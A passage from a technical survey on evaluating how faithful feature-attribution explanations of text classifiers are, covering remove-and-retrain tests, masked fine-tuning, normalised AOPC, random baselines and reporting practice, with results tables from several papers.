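| IMDB | Recurrent | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SST | Recurrent | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST | RoBERTa | – | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | Recurrent | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | Recurrent | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
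| bAbI-3 | RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every dataset and model. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random for the recurrent network but was the best method for RoBERTa. It takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. Attention, which several earlier papers had called unfaithful, was among the best methods for the recurrent network on every dataset except SST. Recursion mattered most on the diabetes records, which are long and repetitive. Gradient scores beat random masking on those records only in the recursive version.

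Steps of 10% are still coarse for long texts. On the diabetes records, one step masks about 51 of the tokens that RoBERTa reads. Masking those 51 in the order given by integrated gradients lowered the F1 score to 65%, but masking only ten tokens, and retraining the model after each one, lowered it to 55%. The large steps leave duplicates behind, which makes explanations look less faithful.

Retraining creates another problem because the masks can reveal the correct label. The importance scores explain that label, so the choice of masked words depends on it. Madsen and colleagues give the example of "and", which might be weakly associated with positive reviews. Suppose 100 reviews contain it, 60 positive and 40 negative, and the explanation highlights it only in the positive ones. After masking, "and" remains only in the 40 negative reviews, so the retrained model can learn that it always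 indicates a negative review, although it was barely informative before. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly at 60% masking. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

### Training on stripped inputs

A model can also learn to handle missing words before anyone explains its predictions. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) recommend this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they reject the usual reason for it, which is that it is unclear whether the output changed because evidence was lost or because the input was strange. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, since replacing the tokens changed the output. A different model, one familiar with such inputs, might have responded differently.

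Hase and colleagues argue that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for an input containing only the mask token, which never appeared in that training. This output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. If "superb" gets a positive probability of 0.95, its importance is 0.05 if the mask token gets 0.90, but 0.75 if the mask token gets 0.20. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

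Their solution, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each text in a training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. Choosing the tokens at random saves computation, because computing real explanations during training could take thousands of model runs per text. The trained models lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average over six datasets.

Hase and colleagues tested which replacement operators disturb a model least by removing the same random tokens in five ways and comparing the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2. Mask tokens and blocked attention did best for ordinary models. On SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa, and zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT. Averaging over words suggested by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best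 operator, though the suggested words may have caused errors by adding evidence of their own.

The good result for mask tokens probably comes from the original training of BERT and RoBERTa, since the same operator did badly with the instruction-following Gemma model. Hase and colleagues tested Counterfactual Training on BERT with every operator except the averaging one. The training almost eliminated the differences between operators and raised accuracy on stripped texts by up to 22.9 points.

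The training also changed the faithfulness scores, given here in percentage points. "Random search" tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score.

| Dataset | Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
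| SNLI | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ | Random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

Many scores got worse, which Hase and colleagues attribute to the ordinary models' erratic behaviour on strange inputs. If fragments can easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1, a search will find some that score well. The sufficiency scores on SNLI fit this explanation, because random search had found sets of tokens that made the ordinary model more confident than the full text did.

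The comprehensiveness scores may also be lower because Counterfactual Training teaches a model to predict the right label from whatever words remain, for example by using "terrible" when "awful" is missing. Removing "awful" then changes the prediction less, even if the ordinary model's response to the missing word was not an artefact. The training also matches the sufficiency test better than the comprehensiveness test, since both the training and the sufficiency test remove 50 to 95% of the tokens, while the comprehensiveness test removes only 5 to 50%.

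### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, cover the whole range of removal sizes. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a masked language model on batches in which half the texts are intact. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask tokens at random at that rate. Use both intact and masked texts to decide when to stop training.
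2. Check that texts masked according to an explanation are in-distribution for the resulting model.
3. Draw the curve by masking the top 10% of tokens, recomputing the importance scores on the masked text, and masking another 10%, until none are left. Compare it with the curve for random masking.

The last stage is Recursive ROAR without the retraining. Skipping the retraining also prevents the leak, because the model never trains on texts masked using an explanation and so cannot learn to predict the label from the masks.

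The check is needed because the model trains on random masks, while the masks used in testing depend on the explanation. In the statistical test used, MaSF, the researchers first record the network's internal values on randomly masked validation texts. They then measure how extreme the values are for test texts masked according to each explanation, and combine the results into one p-value for the test set. A p-value below 0.05 means the masked texts count as out-of-distribution.

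After masked fine-tuning, the masked texts passed the in-distribution test in almost every case. After ordinary fine-tuning they generally failed, except on BoolQ, perhaps because its training set was too small for fine-tuning to undo the model's ability to handle the mask token. A few datasets, including bAbI-2, failed at 100% masking even after masked fine-tuning. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar attribute these failures to the test, which had been given few fully masked texts, and note that the model's accuracy on such texts matched that of always guessing the most common class. A pass does not prove that the texts are in-distribution, but it is more evidence than earlier studies offered.

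The researchers tested two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found that accuracy on intact texts did not fall, and on some tasks it improved. Training took about twice as many passes through the data, and on two bAbI tasks up to three of five runs of the larger model failed to converge properly. Masking every training text, instead of half of them, reduced accuracy and made these failures more common.

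Explanations scored much higher than under Recursive ROAR. The table compares unsigned importance scores for the smaller RoBERTa, on the same percentage scale as before.

| Dataset | Importance measure | Masked fine-tuning | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| SST-2 | Input × gradient | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| SST-2 | Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-2 | Gradient | 96.3 | 57.8 |
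| bAbI-2 | Input × gradient | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| bAbI-2 | Integrated gradients | 98.3 | 42.0 |

The three measures rank in the same order on SST-2. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients moves from last place to first, but its new score is too close to the plain gradient's to separate the two clearly. Higher scores do not by themselves make masked fine-tuning the better test, because they come from a different model and the absence of leakage would raise them even if the explanations were no more faithful. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call the comparison imperfect for these reasons.

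Leave-one-out scoring did far better than the gradient methods. With signed scores it reached 171.3 on SST-2, and a search that optimised the masking order reached 187.3. Scores can exceed 100 because a signed ranking removes the words that support the right answer first and leaves those that oppose it, so the model's accuracy falls below its level with no words at all. Leave-one-out and the search also benefit from using the same operator as the test, and masked fine-tuning does not remove this advantage.

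### Is it still the same model?

A retrained model has the same architecture as the original but may rely on different words. The curve could therefore measure how much information the removed words carried in the dataset rather than how much the original model relied on them. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why an image classifier chose one class over another, makes this distinction by describing AOPC as a measure of a particular model and ROAR as more of an indication of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

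Retraining can make a faithful explanation score too low or an unfaithful one score too high. If the original model used only "awful" and the retrained one switches to "terrible", a faithful explanation gets no credit. Now suppose the original model was badly trained and ignores "superb", but an explanation highlights it. Removing "superb" from the data could still lower the accuracy of a new model that would have learned to use it, and the explanation would wrongly get credit.

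Hooker and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They reply that if accuracy falls by more than it does for random removal, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the features were useless or the data contain duplicates, which should cause a sharp drop at some larger removal size. The first part of this reply relies on the original model using whatever a new model could learn. That is a reasonable assumption when the original has learned its task well, but it is false for the badly trained model.

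Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, provide stronger evidence that a better ROAR score need not mean that an explanation contains more information about the original model. They altered importance maps for images with operations that used neither the model nor the data. Such operations cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to ROAR's bias toward blurry masks. Blurring has no exact equivalent for words, so the size of this effect for text is unclear, but the same reasoning applies.

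The Recursive ROAR paper largely accepts the objection. It says that the method evaluates an architecture on a task, and that the spread over five training runs indicates what to expect from a single model. This answer is useful to someone choosing an attribution method for future models, but not to someone who has to explain one model's decision.

Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning avoid the objection differently, because the model trained to handle missing words is the same one that makes the predictions and is explained and tested. This works only if the developer trains the model this way before deployment. Fine-tuning a copy of a finished model brings the objection back, because the copy may rely on different words even if it is equally accurate on intact texts.

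### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) try to repair retraining itself in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). They object that ROAR rewards a method for finding every feature that could help with the task, when an explanation is only meant to find the features that the model used. Any useful feature left in the data can keep the retrained model's accuracy high.

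The worst case, which they call the "Sign issue", occurs when scores can be negative. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so features that count strongly against a class stay in that class's examples, but are removed from the examples of another class that they count in favour of. Their presence then clearly reveals the label, as with "and" in the negative reviews.

A feature can support a class and still get a negative score for it. Suppose a topic classifier is evenly split between "hockey" and "baseball", and the word "season" adds 0.5 to the raw score for hockey and 2 to the raw score for baseball. The probability of hockey falls from 0.50 to 0.18, so the word gets a negative score for hockey.

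One fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and retrain on those, which turns ROAR from a perturbation test into a reservation test. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they also propose retraining only its last layer. If the retrained layer can recover the class, the original hidden layers must have extracted the necessary information from the kept features. But the original last layer may not have used that information, so this only partly answers the "different model" objection.

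They tested these variants on three small image datasets. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image.

| Ranking | ROAR (lower is better) | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | Keep and retrain last layer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| Gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 59.2% |
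| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |

Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and integrated gradients came last. When the top features were kept instead of removed, the order reversed, and integrated gradients also came first on the other two datasets.

Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features, but dismissed the test because it barely separated the attribution methods. Cai and colleagues answer that the earlier comparison mixed signed with squared scores. Squaring removes the sign, so ROAR overrated the squared methods and seemed better at telling methods apart than it was. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring alone lifted the basic methods slightly above random. But the best squared methods did far better than that, so the sign cannot fully explain the results.

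The evidence for the new test is less convincing than the diagnosis of the old one. Cai and colleagues cite the fact that integrated gradients won, as theory led them to expect, as support for the test. But the test fills removed pixels with the same blank value that integrated gradients uses as its starting point, which may favour that method. On ImageNet, they measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the top features. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 for one network but only 3.31 for another, where it was hardly better than random. They blame the method and suggest two plausible causes in its calculations. They may be right, but if they blame the method when a result contradicts the theory, a result that agrees with the theory is only weak evidence for the test. They also ran no experiments on text.

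### When each form is affordable

Full retraining is realistic only for small models and fast attribution methods, because it needs importance scores for every training text and new training runs for each method and removal size. For RoBERTa on IMDB, Madsen, Meade and colleagues report that computing takes 10 minutes with gradient scores and 2 hours 10 minutes with integrated gradients. They consider the procedure infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models. Full retraining is useful for learning which attribution method tends to find the informative words for a given architecture and task. The recursive version is better when texts contain repeated evidence.

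Retraining only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, takes about a hundredth of the compute of full retraining. It tests whether the kept features still contain information that the existing hidden layers can extract. It is therefore an option for larger classifiers whose weights are available, although its value for text is untested.

Masked fine-tuning takes one training run, and the resulting model can be used for any number of explanations. For the smaller RoBERTa, drawing the curves for all 16 datasets took 38 minutes per training run, not counting the importance scores. Of the three forms, only training on stripped or masked texts shows what a particular deployed model relies on for a particular text. The developer has to plan for it in advance, and the version that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar tested also requires a masked language model. For a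 finished model that nobody can retrain, the ordinary curves with several replacement operators remain the only direct test.

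## Baselines and normalisation: when two scores can be compared

A comprehensiveness AOPC of 0.25 can be nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on the classifier. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues searched for the highest AOPC that any order of removal could reach, and found around 0.3 for one classifier and around 0.8 for another. A raw score therefore reflects both the quality of the ranking and the way the model responds to missing words.

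### Similar classifiers, different scores

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets in *Robust Infidelity*. They ranked the tokens with integrated gradients and replaced them one at a time with an unknown-word token until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is one minus the share of tokens replaced, averaged over texts and given here as a percentage. A text whose prediction never changes scores zero.

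| Dataset | Model | F1 score | Fidelity | Texts whose prediction never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% |
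| Climate change tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% |
| Climate change tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classify about equally well, but BERT's fidelity is 2.6 times RoBERTa's. An earlier study had found a gap in the same direction and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on class imbalance. About 91% of the comments in their validation data are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A classifier that correctly keeps answering "not toxic" therefore gets a low fidelity score.

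A good ranking can also score zero. One film review in their data contains the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", and the explanation ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking those three words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%, but masking more words raised it back to 95% when only the word "words" was left. The prediction never changed, so the text contributed nothing to the score. The dip would have raised an AOPC somewhat, but the AOPC would also have included the recovery, which depends on how this classifier handles a row of unknown-word tokens.

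Further training can also change the score substantially. BERT's fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments was 10.3. After training on adversarial examples, which are texts altered to fool the classifier, its fidelity ranged from 32.1 to 80.5, depending on the attack used. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the score "sensitivity to iterative masking". They accept using it to compare explanations of one model but advise against using it to compare models.

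### The range open to a score

Edin and colleagues show where such differences can come from by comparing the four-input weighted sum described earlier with three other small models. All four models output 1 when every input is 1. For each model, Edin and colleagues compute the AOPC for every order of removal, averaging from the first removal onward.

| Model | Output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
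|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated | 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Duplicates | 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Combinations | 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A perfect explanation scores 0.75 for the spread model and 0.90 for the concentrated one, only because the concentrated model relies mostly on a single input. In the last two rows, the worst possible ranking for the combinations model (0.65) outscores the best possible ranking for the duplicates model (0.60). This happens because removing x₁ immediately lowers the combinations model's output by 0.7, but doesn't change the duplicates model's output while x₂ is present.

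Their remedy, Normalized AOPC or NAOPC, places a score within the range available for that model and text:

NAOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The normalisation limits are the lowest and highest AOPC across all possible orderings of the text's tokens, using the same replacement operator. Since sufficiency is comprehensiveness with the ranking reversed, both use the same limits. After normalisation, the best possible comprehensiveness is 1 and the best possible sufficiency is 0.

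Suppose the same attribution method explains two models, A and B, on the same text:

| | Raw comprehensiveness AOPC | Lower limit | Upper limit | NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |

B has the higher raw score, but even the worst ranking would have scored 0.30, half of B's 0.60. A's explanation comes much closer to the best one available, so A scores higher after normalisation.

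### Finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries every order of removing tokens. A text of *N* tokens has *N*! orders, or about 479 million for 12 tokens, and Edin and colleagues give *N*! as the number of model runs. Fewer runs are enough, because the model's output depends only on which tokens are missing, not on the order of removal. A 12-token text has only 4,096 possible versions, so a program can run the model once on each and combine the stored results. But the number of versions doubles with every extra token and passes a million at 20, so exact limits are practical only for short texts.

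For longer texts they use beam search, which builds an order one token at a time. At each step it tries adding each remaining token to each partial order it has kept, then keeps the *B* resulting orders with the largest total drop so far, or the smallest for the lower limit. This takes on the order of *B* × *N*² model runs. With *B* = 5 and BERT, a 100-token text took about a minute on a data-centre GPU, and a 512-token text about ten minutes. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so each text needs only one search, however many methods are compared.

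To choose *B*, they double it until the limits stop changing. Five was enough on most datasets, but AG-News, a set of news items with a median length of 37 words, needed 1,000, or more than a million runs per text. They suspect that some words in these items have an effect only when several of them are removed together. A narrow search would then discard a removal order early, before the combined effect appeared.

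If the beam is too small, the search can miss the best order, and any such error makes the estimated range too narrow. Good rankings then score higher than they should, and a very good one can score above 1.

### What normalisation changed

Edin and colleagues scored eight attribution methods on twelve publicly available classifiers, each based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 and trained on one of five datasets. They then compared rankings by AOPC with rankings by NAOPC, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

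| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The ranking of the models often changed a lot, especially for sufficiency, while the ranking of the methods within a model mostly stayed the same. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept their exact order but the methods did not. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare raw AOPC scores across models, and they think the conclusions drawn from those comparisons may need another look. One of the eleven, by Hase and colleagues, compared ordinary models with models trained on stripped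 inputs.

They conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for ranking methods within one model, though they add that they tested too few models and tasks to be sure. For a single text this must be right, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive one cannot change the order. But normalising can change the ranking when scores are averaged over texts. Suppose one text has a range of 0 to 0.8 and another 0 to 0.1. Method P scores 0.60 and 0.02 on them, and method Q scores 0.50 and 0.08. P has the higher raw average (0.31 against 0.29), but Q has the higher normalised average (0.71 against 0.48), because normalising gives the second text as much weight as the first. I would not call either average the correct one, because texts where removal matters a great deal dominate the raw average, and the normalised average magnifies noise in texts where removal hardly matters.

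Differences between models remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, such as the assumption that each word is independent. The objection from Crothers and colleagues still applies, because the limits used for normalisation also come from masked texts. NAOPC therefore measures how close a ranking comes to the best order for a particular model and masking operator, including any odd effects the masks have on the model's output.

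The NAOPC expected by chance also varies between models. Averaging over all 24 orders for each of the four small models gives normalised scores of 0.50 for the spread and concentrated models, 0.33 for the duplicates model and 0.67 for the combinations model. A score of 0.60 is therefore above chance for the first three and below chance for the fourth. In the example with models A and B, B's 0.50 could be above, at or below chance.

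### Cheaper scales

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* proposes a correction that needs only one extra model run, on the empty text. In ERASER's notation, with ∅ for the empty text:

normalised comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x∖r)] / [m(x) − m(∅)]

normalised sufficiency = [m(r) − m(∅)] / [m(x) − m(∅)]

Higher is better for both scores, and the paper limits them to the range 0 to 1. The denominator, called the null difference, is the full drop from the whole text to no text.

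The correction is for classifiers that have a strong default. For the harmless Wikipedia comment with an empty rationale, the null difference equals the raw sufficiency of 0.029, so the normalised sufficiency is 0. In FEVER, deleting the human rationale damaged "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. This gap disappeared after normalisation, which suggests that it came from the model's default. Similar gaps between classes in Movies and MultiRC remained.

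A normalised score can exceed 1, because deleting words can push the probability below that of the empty text. For the review "dull plot but superb acting", the classifier gives the full text a 0.90 probability of being positive and the empty text 0.50. Keeping only "superb" gives a score of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.40, or 0.875. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, which gives a score of 0.50 / 0.40, or 1.25. The cut-off reduces this to 1 and hides the drop below the empty text. A small null difference is a bigger problem. If the full text scores 0.98 and the empty text 0.97, a change of 0.005 in the output moves the normalised score by half the scale.

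Another option is to divide a score by that of a random ranking. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* does this after applying the empty-text correction, so a value above 1 is better than chance. For French, comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 for a French RoBERTa model and 1.055 for its multilingual counterpart, although the multilingual model was slightly more accurate.

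Ratios are unreliable when the random score is close to zero. ERASER's random comprehensiveness on BoolQ was 0.000, which would make any ratio meaningless. Ratios for sufficiency also have a ceiling. If random words preserve 80% of the output, a perfect rationale can reach only 1.25, compared with 5 if they preserve 20%.

For Recursive ROAR, Madsen and colleagues use a percentage scale called the relative area between curves, which does not divide by the random score. It divides the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve by the area between the random curve and a flat line at the model's performance with everything masked. Suppose accuracy under random masking is 90%, 80% and 50% when 0, half and all of the tokens are masked, and accuracy under the explanation's order is 90%, 60% and 50%. With straight lines between the points, the first area is 10 and the second is 25,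 so the score is 40%. Unlike NAOPC, this scale has a fixed value for chance, 0%, but a ranking would reach 100% only if masking in its order destroyed all the useful information at once.

A random baseline can change a study's conclusion as well as the scale of its scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested explanations on texts from outside the domain of the model's training data. In many cases, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were better on these texts than on familiar ones, the opposite of what they expected. They judged the result misleading and recommended using random rankings as the baseline. If a model's output changes more on unfamiliar text no matter which words one removes, random rankings will score higher too, and only the margin over them is evidence about the explanation.

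### Testing against random rationales

An explanation can score better than a random one by luck. DFKI's catalogue lists 13 studies, going back to 2016, that test against random explanations, and Basu and Chakraborty built their ICE framework around such a test. They criticise ERASER for having no random baseline. This is inaccurate, since ERASER's results include random rankings, but a single average for those rankings doesn't show how often a random ranking would score as well as the explanation on a given text.

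ICE keeps the top 20% of tokens and computes how much of the output survives, using the same fraction as the normalised sufficiency above. It then does the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so chance is 50%. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

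Basu and Chakraborty prefer the win rate as their main measure because it stays stable when the null difference is small. They applied the test to attention and gradient scores for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. With deletion as the operator, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient scores for Llama 3.1 selected the word "a", which did worse than every random set.

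Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and only two were below 40%. The paper's 95% intervals for other combinations extend two to six points either way, so several of the nine may be no different from chance. The result is still poor, because an explanation that does no better than random words is of little use.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that comparing an explanation with random sets under the same operator cancels the effect of strange inputs. Their own results suggest that it does so only in part, so a random baseline does not replace testing with a second operator. They used deletion and an operator that fills the gaps with passages from other texts, after filtering out words that give away the label. For Llama 3.2, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with filled gaps on e-SNLI, but rose from 71.3% to 91.8% on IMDB. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the two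 operators gave nearly the same win rate, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

The number of random sets limits what the test can detect. With 50 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. That is low enough for testing one text but not hundreds, because some will look significant by luck. Basu and Chakraborty correct for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which they use to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. In their tests of BERT they used 100 random sets and usually 500 texts. If they applied the correction across all 500, no text could count as significant unless at least 50 did, so the share of significant texts could only be zero or at least 10%. The published shares fit this pattern. On SST-2, LIME's share was 11.4% and the other methods had 0%, while on IMDB gradients had 57.4% and attention 33.2%. A reported 0% may therefore mean only that the share was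 below 10%. For a single text to count as significant on its own, the test would need about 5,000 random sets per text.

### Averages and single decisions

An explanation method can beat chance on average and still fail on the decision someone cares about. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. They gave Laya, an open-weight model of this kind, 1,000 virtual assistant requests in each of two languages. For each request, Laya chose among five descriptions of what the user wanted.

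Words were ranked by leave-one-out score and deleted in that order, and the model's output probability after each deletion was divided by the probability before any deletion. The area under the curve of these ratios is lower when the probability falls faster.

| Language | Version of Laya | Area, most important first | Area, random order | Correlation between probability and area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
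| Portuguese | Multilingual, fine-tuned | 0.631 | 0.790 | +0.25 |
| Portuguese | Multilingual | 0.490 | 0.675 | −0.38 |
| English | Multilingual | 0.514 | 0.693 | −0.13 |
| English | English | 0.555 | 0.723 | +0.09 |

The explanations score better than random order by 0.16 to 0.19 in all four cases. The last column gives the correlation between the confidence of a decision and the quality of its explanation. These correlations are weak to moderate and differ in sign, so a high probability does not indicate which explanations to trust.

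Two decisions by the fine-tuned version illustrate this. When asked for the time difference between California and New York, the model gave the correct request type a probability of 0.997. Deleting the word "horária" removed nearly all of that probability, giving an area of 0.05. When asked for notifications about calendar events, its probability was 0.9999 and the area was 0.998.

The second result probably reflects a default decision rather than redundant evidence, which is Brom and Weigang's explanation. The area summarises 11 points on the curve, the last of which is the empty text, so it can reach 0.998 only if the model still gives the same answer a probability above 0.95 with no words. Brom and Weigang also report that, on empty requests, this version picks the most common option in its training data 66% of the time. If the decision was a default, no ranking of the words could have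 scored well, and checking the null difference would have revealed the problem.

They also developed a more exact test for single decisions. They divide each request into at most eight pieces and run the model on every subset, which takes at most 256 runs. They can then calculate a ranking's percentile among all possible orderings of the pieces, of which there are up to 40,320. Rankings by exact Shapley value had an average percentile between 93 and 95. Leave-one-out rankings were 5 to 23 percentile points worse, even though they use the same operator as the test, because leave-one-out misses words that act as backups for each other.

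Confidence helped only slightly here too, as going from a probability of 50% to 99.995% raised the expected percentile by 4 to 10 points. Brom and Weigang conclude that anyone who needs a faithful explanation of a particular decision has to measure faithfulness for that decision.

### What to report

1. **The baseline.** Every score needs the score of random rankings beside it, for the same model, texts, removal sizes and operator. The random sets should also have the same shape as the rationale. If the rationale is one continuous phrase, scattered random words are an unfair comparison, because they break up the text more. The average output on the full and the empty text should be there too, so that readers can spot a strong default.

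2. **The number of random orders.** For an average over several hundred texts, ten orders per text, as in ERASER, are normally plenty, since most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of texts. A claim about one text needs more. With 50 orders, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and with 1,000 it has one of 1.6. For short texts, trying every order removes this error altogether.

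3. **The interval.** For each text, subtract the average random score from the explanation's score. Then draw texts at random with replacement, average the differences, repeat this a couple of thousand times, and report the middle 95% of the averages. Resampling the random orders alone would make the interval far too narrow. To compare two attribution methods, do the same with the difference between their scores on each text. This interval assumes a fixed number of texts. Someone who keeps adding texts until the result looks good needs a method that allows for it, such as the confidence sequences in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on experiments that alter a network's internal workings.

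4. **Comparisons between models.** Raw AOPC scores should not decide these. NAOPC is the best available scale when the texts are short enough or the budget is large enough, with the random ranking's NAOPC next to it. Where it is too expensive, the margin over random rankings is informative for each model separately, but a larger margin may only mean that the model's output has more room to fall.

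5. **Single cases.** An average should come with the share of texts on which the explanation beat most random orders. When the explanation of one decision matters, such as a refused loan, the relevant figures are that decision's own curve, its null difference and its percentile among random orders. If the null difference is close to zero, the honest report is that the output barely depended on the text, and the ranking should go unscored.

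## Scoring explanations of generative language models

A classifier returns one probability per class, which gives both curves an obvious quantity to track. A generative language model produces text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The number of steps ranges from a few for a short answer to thousands for an essay, and each step may depend on different words in the prompt. Before drawing either curve, an evaluator has to decide which part of this process counts as the output.

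### Which output to track

The nearest equivalent of a class probability is the probability of the answer that the model gave to the full prompt. The researcher holds that answer fixed, shortens the prompt and checks how probable the same answer has become. The probabilities of an answer's tokens multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms:

log p(a | x) = Σ log p(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of answer a

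Suppose a model answers "Addis Ababa", giving "Addis" a probability of 0.80 and then "Ababa" 0.99. Removing "Ethiopia" from the prompt lowers the probability of "Addis" to 0.08 but leaves "Ababa" at 0.99, because almost nothing else follows "Addis". The answer's natural log-probability falls by 2.30, entirely because of the first token. Long answers contain many tokens like "Ababa", so averaging over every token can hide the few steps at which the prompt mattered.

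Logarithms also change which drops count as large. A fall in the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.08 lowers the log-probability by 2.30, and so does a fall from 0.008 to 0.0008, although the first matters far more to anyone reading the answer. Because log-probability has no lower bound, a few prompts on which the answer becomes almost impossible can dominate a dataset average.

The alternatives trade one weakness for another:

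| Output tracked | What the model must return | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | No floor, and later tokens follow from earlier ones |
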